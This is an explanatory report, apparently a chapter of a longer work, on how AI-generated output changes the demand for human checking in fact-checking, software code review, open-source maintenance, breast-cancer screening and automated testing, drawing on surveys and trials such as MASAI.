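Nobody has a good measure of how much false or AI-made content circulates, and the available figures are indirect. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 50 per cent of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge and 42 per cent a moderate one. On X, human note writers said the post contained manipulated media in 13 per cent of their notes, and AI writers in 39 per cent. That difference reflects who chose the posts more than how common fakes are. The largest feed for AI writers contains about 24,000 posts a day, but a post can enter it because one user asked X's chatbot whether it was true, and many such posts are true.

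Even a reliable count of false claims would not show how many fact-checkers the world needs, because a thousand copies of the same claim may need only one investigation. Software can then help find the copies. *Community Notes Across Platforms*, for example, matched claims that already had a helpful note on X to posts on Bluesky. More false claims also do not by themselves bring more funding for checking. In 2025, most fact-checking organizations saw synthetic media as a serious problem, yet more of them cut staff than hired.

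### More checks from fewer people

AI could still let a smaller workforce check more claims. Suppose a donor gives an organisation $300,000 a year, staff cost $50 an hour and each check takes ten hours. The grant pays for 6,000 hours of work, or 600 checks. If AI halves the time per check at little cost, the same grant produces 1,200 checks. Because the budget is fixed, paid work stays at 6,000 hours, just as hours stay the same at an elasticity of 1 in the consultancy example. If the donor then cuts the grant by a third, the organisation can pay for only 4,000 hours but can still publish 800 checks.

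There is little sign yet that fact-checkers as a group are producing more. Ryan (2025) reported in *2025 census* that the number of fact-check articles had fallen by about 6 per cent. In the network's survey, more than half of organisations had built AI tools into their work, but the share covering each listed topic also fell in 2025, with climate science dropping from 75 to 56 per cent. Lost funding may have hidden a gain in productivity, and covering fewer topics does not necessarily mean publishing fewer checks.

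Newsrooms may also pay more to authenticate pictures and videos before using them. Unlike ordinary readers, a broadcaster has a private reason to check, because showing a faked video of a bombing damages its reputation. This could support paid work even if public fact-checking keeps shrinking. The share of surveyed organisations with budgets of at least $1 million rose from 11 to 17 per cent in 2025, which would fit growth at large news companies but could also reflect which organisations answered. Fact-checkers' income from media partnerships fell that year, however, so if newsrooms are spending more on authentication, the money is probably going to their own staff and tools.

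## Code review when AI writes most of the code

A software company has a stronger reason to pay for checking than someone reading a fact-check, because it loses customers when its code fails. Software companies also keep detailed records of who reviewed what. Code review therefore provides some of the best data on what happens to human checking when output grows quickly.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which lists the lines to add and remove and explains why. Automatic tests usually run first. A colleague then reads the change and comments on particular lines. If the change lets an online shop accept discount codes, for example, the reviewer might ask what happens when a customer enters the same code twice, or point out that another part of the program already calculates discounts. The author revises the change, and the reviewer approves or rejects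 it. After approval, the author merges it into the main program.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. The colleague who read the discount change can repair it when the author is on holiday. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, list finding defects, knowledge transfer and shared ownership among the goals of review. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". An automated review may find the same bugs, but no second person learns the code from it.

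### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit how much they could spend on AI coding tools. By April 2026 it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer opened 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

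Developers started using AI in different months, which helped the researchers estimate how much of the increase AI caused. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be four pull requests a month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers began using AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so this method cannot show whether AI caused it.

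Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier number. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
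|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 47% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But reviewers would be unlikely to find less to say about larger changes unless the code had improved or they were reading less closely.

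Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from start to finish at the 2025 peak. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. Waiting times across all pull requests came much closer to recovering, because a growing share skipped this kind of review.

### The company's figures in four factors

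Output volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that had some kind of review probably changed little, since it was at least 89 per cent before and at least 84 per cent afterwards. Machines reviewed far more changes and people reviewed a smaller proportion, so the human share of checking fell. Fully checking a pull request would probably have taken a person slightly longer, because the study's monthly totals imply that the average one grew by about 16 per cent, from 247 changed lines to 288. The average is far above the median because a few changes are enormous. Reading every line of all the pull requests would have taken about 3.6 times as long as before.

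The company did not record how long people spent on reviews. If a review with a written comment takes 30 minutes and an approval without one takes five, human time per pull request fell by 39 per cent, from 14.2 minutes to 8.7. Total human time still rose 1.9 times because there were so many more pull requests, and each reviewer spent about a quarter more time reviewing.

The conclusion does not depend much on those assumed times. If approvals without comment take no time, total human time rose 1.7 times. If they take as long as the other reviews, it rose 2.4 times. The total could have avoided growing only if each review had become much shorter. AI-written code therefore very likely raised demand for human checking at this company, even though machines took over much of the work. However, people checked each line much less than before.

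### What a stable revert rate leaves out

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier merged change fell slightly at this company, despite the thinner review. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, and there is no clear sign that they had more mistakes to fix.

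But programmers revert a change only if they notice a fault in it and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. If the discount feature occasionally undercharges a customer, nobody may notice for months, and by then other code may depend on it. The researchers had no records of outages or reported bugs. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. Revert rates also don't reflect confusing or duplicated code, which works but makes later changes slower.

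In one case from Newman and colleagues' interviews, an AI-written change fixed the intended problem but introduced another that affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change.

The company was also unusual in that it was enthusiastic about AI, paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software might therefore see a much smaller increase in changes to review. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Still, reviewers elsewhere seem to be under similar pressure. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98 per cent and review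 time by 91 per cent, although review time may include waiting.

### Why releases grew less than code

Users benefit from new code only once somebody releases it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases.

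With agents that write code alongside the developer, the gains shrink more sharply between writing code and releasing it. These agents raised the number of lines changed by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Part of the increase in lines comes from AI's wordy style, but that cannot explain why releases grew so much less than pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work after coding, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If code becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only about 0.25 per cent more code for each hour of that effort. Code and human effort are therefore strong complements, and even free code would raise finished output by only a limited amount unless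 the later stages also sped up.

The estimate is rough because the researchers fitted a simplified model to the data on autocomplete and did not measure hours spent reviewing. Counting releases may also understate what users get, because a project that publishes monthly makes twelve releases a year however much new code each one contains.

Weak demand for software may also limit the growth of review work. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have trouble finding them. Either way, there is little sign yet of the large unmet demand for software that a Jevons effect would require. Many of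 these apps may also come from people working alone, whose output creates no paid checking because they have no colleague to review their code.

### How reviewers describe the work

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of developers said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Almost half said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Code authors also seem to understand their own work less well. Among developers who could compare, 49 per cent said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26 per cent said this happened less often.

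The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Reviewing twice as much with the same care would take 12 to 20 hours, up to half a normal working week, which helps explain why people cut corners. One interviewee said colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewers' work is changing too. Seventy-one per cent said they now focus more on a change's design and purpose, partly because AI tools catch many small errors first. But 62 per cent said that reviewing felt less like mentoring, and some interviewees complained that authors passed review comments straight to an AI. Opinions were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code.

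Most people who used AI to help them review said it made their reviews better and faster, but AI users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. This is probably because people with the longest queues are the most eager for help, but it also suggests that AI assistance has not eliminated the backlog. Only 9 per cent of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

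### Open-source projects limit what they accept

Anyone can usually propose a change to open-source software, and the maintainers who review it are often volunteers. A contributor can save hours by using AI, while the maintainers spend their own time checking the code. One reviewer called a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour" unfair and unsustainable.

That comment comes from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, many of them recruited through open-source projects. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent had seen the number of pull requests needing review rise since AI-authored ones became common. Most did not reject AI-written code outright, but only 19 per cent said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who or what wrote the code. Two-thirds wanted an AI-authored change to pass its automatic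 tests before they looked at it, and 42 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

Reviewers often wanted more than passing tests before accepting a change. The survey asked about a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the tests passed, 52 per cent of reviewers would probably accept a human's refactor without further explanation, but only 20 per cent would accept an AI's. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation. For security-sensitive changes, only 8 per cent were willing to accept a human's and 5 per cent an AI's.

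In 2026, GitHub gave maintainers the option to turn pull requests off entirely or accept them only from chosen collaborators, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with exceptions for trusted contributors, according to *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). A contributor who reaches the cap has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that this makes people choose their best work before asking anyone to read it, which would mean contributors do some of the checking.

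Reports of security flaws create a similar burden. Since 2019, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had paid a "bug bounty" to people who found real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty would close at the end of January. He told etn.se that the project had to slow the flood of bad reports "in order not to drown" (*cURL removes bug bounties*). Most AI-generated reports were nonsense, but the maintainers had to spend a lot of time showing that.

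A bug bounty can make it worthwhile to send reports that are usually invalid. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and one AI-written report in 100 is valid. Each report is worth an average of $10 to the sender, which is plenty if it takes a minute to produce. If a maintainer needs an hour to dismiss each invalid report, the project spends 99 hours on false alarms for every real flaw. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed the rewards for "overload and abuse".

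Ending the rewards may also discourage useful work. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections (Tsai, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*). The project still accepts reports. It briefly moved them to GitHub, then returned in March to HackerOne, its previous platform, because Stenberg considered the move a mistake (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

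Few large projects have banned AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required disclosure of AI use. Tighter rules may shut out good newcomers. Another study they cite estimated that AI-generated contributions led projects to accept 18 per cent fewer of the changes proposed by one-time contributors, though some of the extra rejections may have been deserved.

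### Whether every change needs a human reader

Some companies have stopped requiring human review. Newman and colleagues report that OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems in which AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". By contrast, the guidelines of the Debian operating-system project and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request for security and responsibility.

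The case for dropping the requirement is that human review is now the slowest step and often adds little. At the company that doubled its output, most human reviews were already approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise as human review declined. Many checks also fail the buyer's rule from earlier because they cost more than they save. Suppose a 15-minute review costs $25 and catches half of all errors, and 5 per cent of changes contain one. The review saves an average of only $5 on an internal report where an error costs $200, but $2,500 on a payment system where an error costs $100,000.

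The strength of this argument depends partly on whether automated reviewers catch the errors that people would. They may be especially likely to miss errors when the code does what the author asked for but the request itself was wrong. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of developers said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15 per cent disagreed.

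The buyer's rule also leaves out the knowledge that people gain from reviewing. One unread change does little harm, but after a thousand of them a team may no longer understand its own product. If its payment system then fails, someone may have to learn how it works before repairing it. Teams could maintain their understanding in other ways, such as reading a sample of changes or discussing designs before any code is written. One engineering manager asks authors to attach a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it. If AI becomes reliable at explaining and repairing code, losing this knowledge will matter less.

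The developer who submits an AI-written change can take responsibility for it, test it and answer questions about it without necessarily reading every line. In Newman and colleagues' survey, the remedy developers most often chose as one of the most helpful was a self-review by the author before anyone else sees the change. This still takes human work, but some of it moves from the reviewer to the author, who is better placed to know what the change was for.

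More than half of the reviewers asked said they had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36 per cent assess a change's risk to decide how much attention it deserves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Requiring human approval for every change would not achieve the same thing, because an overloaded reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

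## Radiology, where rules decide how many people read an image

A software company can decide which code changes a person must read, but in breast cancer screening, national or regional rules often set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Changing such a rule can nearly halve the amount of human checking, even if radiologists read no faster. Swedish researchers have tested one such change in a large randomised trial.

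### One reader or two

In double reading, two radiologists look at the same mammogram and each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second radiologist may or may not know the first one's decision, according to Imperial College London's description of British practice. If they disagree, another radiologist may settle the case (arbitration), or two radiologists may review the images together at a consensus meeting.

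A second reader finds cancers that the first one misses. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of about 258,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7 per cent of cancers and double reading caught 73.9 per cent, with no increase in false alarms. But most women screened do not have cancer, so this gain takes a lot of reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings, or about 45 hours of work at 50 readings an hour.

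The European Commission's guideline group conditionally recommends double reading for organised screening programmes, based on evidence of moderate certainty. Germany requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the United States, one radiologist generally reads each mammogram. The difference is probably largely organisational. European programmes invite whole age groups and can assign readers centrally, whereas American practices read their own patients' images and insurers generally pay for one reading.

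### Computer-aided detection

Radiologists first used software to help read mammograms in the late 1990s. The software, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. American regulators approved it in 1998, and a few years later Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying extra when radiologists used it. Most American screening mammograms were eventually read with it.

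The results were disappointing. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which the detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced the software. That increase could have been due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false alarms and higher costs. In 2015 Joshua Fenton, who had led the study of in situ cancers, published an article titled *Is it time to stop paying for computer-aided mammography?*

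The extra payment gave practices a reason to buy the software whether or not it improved their reading. The software saved no human work, because it was designed for a radiologist to read every image and then consider its marks.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to one of two procedures.

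In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. For the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists in both groups could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

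Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12 per cent fewer than the control group's 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and narrowly did so.

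The AI group therefore had fewer human readings and better detection. It received the scores, the marks and the instructions for the riskiest cases together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. All the reading took place at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and a single AI system. An interim analysis found more in situ cancers in the AI group (60 against 38), so some of the extra detections may have led to unnecessary treatment. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI.

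### How the routing rule saves work

The interim analysis covered about 80,000 women and reported a 44.3 per cent cut in reading workload, almost all of which follows from the rule for assigning readers. The table reconstructs the AI group's total, counting each consensus meeting as two extra readings because two radiologists attend.

| | Cases | Readings per case | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
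| Risk score 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 1 | 36,815 |
| Risk score 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 5,750 |
| No score because the software failed | 306 | 2 | 612 |
| Consensus meetings | 1,584 | 2 | 3,168 |
| Total | | | 46,345 |

The control group was almost the same size and needed 83,231 readings. In general, if a share *s* of examinations goes to one reader instead of two and a share *c* goes to a consensus meeting, then

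share of readings saved = *s* ÷ (2 + 2*c*)

In MASAI, *s* was 0.92 and *c* was 0.04 in both groups, so the saving was 0.92 ÷ 2.08, or 44 per cent. Even if every examination had gone to a single reader, the saving would have been only 48 per cent. Saving more would require holding fewer consensus meetings or having no person read some of the images.

These figures count readings. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but they estimate that, at 50 readings an hour, the AI procedure saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The true saving could be smaller if radiologists take longer over an image when nobody else will read it. Radiologists also recalled more women for further tests in the AI group (861) than in the control group (817), and the workload figure does not include those tests.

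The scores also show where human reading finds the most cancers.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Readings per cancer, without consensus meetings | Time per cancer at 50 readings an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | 102 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 28 | 33 minutes |

If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, there would have been about 81 per cent fewer readings than in the control group. Screening would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers but spared up to 253 healthy women a recall. Whether that is a good trade again depends on the buyer's rule, which here weighs a missed cancer against 100 hours of a radiologist's time. Software that analyses only the images would also miss some reasons for a recall. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls followed symptoms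 the women had reported, such as a lump.

### Who has to sign

Law and payment rules make it difficult to leave images to AI alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Federal rules also require each mammogram report to name the physician who interpreted the images. It is unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a cancer. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist always made the final decision to recall. Lång and colleagues describe this as a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, and say that using AI as the only reader is legally uncertain.

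The signature requirement means at least one person must read each image, but it does not set how long that person spends. A practice paid the same fee for every signed report earns more per hour if AI lets its radiologists finish sooner, and it has little financial reason to add a second reader.

MASAI's rule saves no readings in a system that already uses one reader, so the benefit has to come from better detection or faster reading. The United States is in a similar position. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises a Korean study of single reading that found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it.

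### What screening programmes have changed

New Italian guidelines come closest to adopting the trial's procedure. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports that they suggest using AI to choose between one reader and two, partly because of a shortage of doctors, and presents this as a European first. Denmark's national programme also uses AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reader workload there fell by 33.5 per cent while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. That comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

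Britain is still testing AI for breast screening. Its National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the public screening programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. According to the ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, a trial called EDITH plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. It will compare the cost of the current two readers with the cost of using AI to replace one of them or to sort the images. In one group, AI is used to look for cancers that the human readers may have missed. In another, it is used to decide in advance whether one or two people should read the images, much as in MASAI. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that a human expert will still look at every image.

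The choice of rule matters because AI can also add to human work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a procedure in which two radiologists read every image and the AI sends additional cases to a consensus meeting. This finds more cancers than ordinary double reading, but it doesn't reduce the number of images radiologists read, and some cases take longer.

When AI replaces the second radiologist, each image needs one fewer human reading, but human arbitrators must still settle cases where the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. In a study of 50,000 British women, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, this reduced the overall workload without making accuracy meaningfully worse than with two human readers. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it in some cases where the woman later turned out to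 have cancer, which undid some of the AI's improvement in detection.

### Hinton's forecast and the job market

Many people once expected AI to reduce radiologists' work much faster than this. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 he clarified that he had meant only image analysis, and said he expected radiologists to work with AI.

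The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. The prediction seems to have held up better than the advice. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish mammography trial in the same review as the Korean study, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04). The trial tested only one kind of image and one question, but its result is close to what Hinton predicted.

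The number of American radiologists rose by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, from 34,328 to 38,306, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Relative to population, it rose only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Training positions rose by a third between 2010 and 2025. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, which helps explain why more training has not ended the shortage.

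American employers are still hiring in radiology. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a count of 7,469 open radiology job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Radiologists' pay averaged $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to a survey of only about 177 radiologists by the medical website Medscape (Radiology Business, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). A survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, found a 6.6 per cent rise to $609,684 (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*). Both increases are well above the roughly 3 per cent that Medscape found for doctors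 overall. Some of the increase probably pays for additional work. Caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and the American College of Radiology says that payment rates have been falling, so radiologists may be earning more by reading more images for less money per image.

The British shortage looks worse, but there is less money for hiring. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall at 32 per cent, or 2,313 full-time consultants (senior specialist doctors). This figure rests on the profession's own estimate of how many radiologists safe care requires, not on a count of vacancies. In 2025, 38 per cent of departments had a hiring freeze, twice as many as in 2024.

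Hospitals instead spent £362 million on overtime, temporary doctors and outside companies that read scans remotely. The college calculates that this would have paid for 3,033 full-time consultants, which implies about £119,000 each. Nine in ten heads of department were concerned about the extra work outsourcing causes, such as double-checking the reports that come back.

A saving like MASAI's would not be enough to end the British shortage, even if it were possible for every kind of scan. Consultants spend about 48 per cent of their time reporting on images, and much of the rest goes on meetings, teaching and advising other doctors. Cutting all reporting work by 44 per cent would free only about 21 per cent of their time. In practice the saving would be much smaller, because only one radiologist normally reports on a CT or MRI scan, so there is no second reader to remove.

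### Why there are more scans to read

In England, the number of complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 3.9 per cent a year. The ageing population, a common explanation, accounts for less of the growth in scans than one might expect.

*Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* estimates that if people of each age in the United States kept having as many scans as they do now, imaging would be 17 to 27 per cent higher in 2055 than in 2023, depending on the type of scan. That is an increase of less than 1 per cent a year. Population growth accounts for 73 to 88 per cent of the increase, and ageing for the rest. Britain's population differs, but changes of this size could explain only a small part of growth of 5.9 per cent a year.

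Most of the rest must come from doctors ordering more scans per person. The clearest example is English emergency departments, where CT scans doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24 while attendances per head stayed stable. The Royal College of Radiologists points to clinical guidelines that add scans, doctors' greater caution, and scans replacing a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion. It considers many of these scans unnecessary.

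Cheaper and faster scanning may also have contributed. British departments that use AI to help take images were more likely to say it had increased their workload than reduced it, and the college suggests that faster scanners produce more images to report. If so, reading complements scanning, as checking complements drafting at the consultancy.

There is much less evidence that faster reading has increased demand. By 2025, 58 per cent of British departments used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it and the rest saw no change. One radiologist said AI slowed urgent stroke cases because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to explain why in the report. Some of these tools were new, so their benefits may come later. But if AI has hardly reduced the time needed to read a scan, the growth in radiology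 jobs so far cannot be a Jevons effect. Radiologists have more work mainly because doctors order more scans and people still have to read them.

If reading became much faster, doctors might order more scans, since results would come back sooner. In Britain, much of the time saved would probably go first to the backlog. More than a million scans in 2024/25 missed the 28-day target for a report.

Breast screening has less room for such growth, because the programme decides whom to invite and how often. Under MASAI's rule, a programme would have to screen about 80 per cent more women to keep its radiologists doing as many readings as before. Recent guidelines recommend inviting women from age 40 or 45 up to 74. If each age group were the same size, a programme that adopted this rule and expanded from ages 50 to 69 to ages 45 to 74 would screen 50 per cent more women but still need about 16 per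 cent fewer readers.

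## Machines that check the output of machines

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software sorted the mammograms but a radiologist still read every one. In other fields, machines do the whole check without a person. How much human work remains depends on whether the machine runs a test or fixed rule, uses an AI model to judge the output, or verifies a formal proof.

### Tests and rules

A test runs a program on a case with a known answer and checks whether the program's output matches it. For example, an online shop's test could enter the same discount code twice and confirm that the customer gets only one discount. A rule is a fixed condition that the output must meet, such as "no invoice may exceed its purchase order". Rerunning a test or reapplying a rule costs almost nothing.

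Unless somebody thinks of that case first, the code can pass every test and still give the discount twice. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* cites research that found hidden security weaknesses in AI-written code that had passed its functional tests. People also have to update the tests when the shop changes its discount policy, and work out whether a test failed because of a fault in the code or in the test itself.

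The work of writing tests grows much more with the variety of things to check than with their number. Writing a test for a shop's discounts takes the same time whether the shop runs it ten times or ten million times. AI can write tests too, but a model that misinterprets the request may build the same mistake into both the code and the tests.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that receives an output and some criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. It can check things that are hard to express as a fixed rule, such as whether a reply to a complaint sounds polite. People still have to choose the criteria, measure how often the judge is wrong and handle the cases it refers to them. Hill points out that applying criteria can become cheap while choosing the right ones stays difficult. An AI judge might confirm that an investment proposal meets every item on a checklist, even though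 the checklist omits the biggest risk.

Machine judgements also cost money. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested ways of checking coding agents, AI systems that fix software problems through a long series of steps. Without extra checks, one agent solved 75.5 per cent of the problems. When it had to compare three possible actions at every step, it solved 75.3 per cent and the cost more than tripled. The best method used a small model to score each proposed action and asked for alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4 per cent of steps. The agent then solved 77.2 per cent of the problems, and the cost rose by 9 per cent, not counting the cost of running the small model. The difference in cost is much clearer than the gains of just under two percentage points, which are about as large as the variation between runs or somewhat larger.

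### What an AI reviewer did to maintainers' work

The best evidence on how an AI judge affects human checkers comes from *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, published in November 2026. In February 2025 GitHub released Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to merge to a person. The study uses about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026 to compare changes in monthly activity between 689 maintainers who started using the tool and 1,902 who did not.

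Adopters reviewed 10 per cent more pull requests and made 14 per cent more comments on each, which implies about a quarter more comments in total. Submissions from people rose by about 8 per cent and those from bots by about 5 per cent. Most of the bots were simple programs that, for example, propose an update when a component has a new version. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents.

The increase in submissions from people came mainly in the first month. These submissions later fell below the level among maintainers without the tool, while submissions from bots kept rising. Human submissions also became smaller, with 14 per cent fewer added lines. At any given time, maintainers were about 4 per cent more likely to merge an open pull request from a person if Copilot had reviewed it, but over a fifth less likely to merge one from a bot. The tool may therefore have sped up the review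 of human submissions while bot submissions, which are slower to review, became more common.

Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period. The submission figures also count only pull requests that the maintainer reviewed, so part of the increase could come from maintainers getting through more of their existing queue. The percentages are rough because the researchers added one to every monthly count before taking logarithms. The typical maintainer reviewed hardly any pull requests from bots, so the true rise for bots could be much larger than 5%. The study is good evidence that an AI reviewer does not automatically reduce human reviewing, but the later fall in human submissions leaves the long-run effect unclear.

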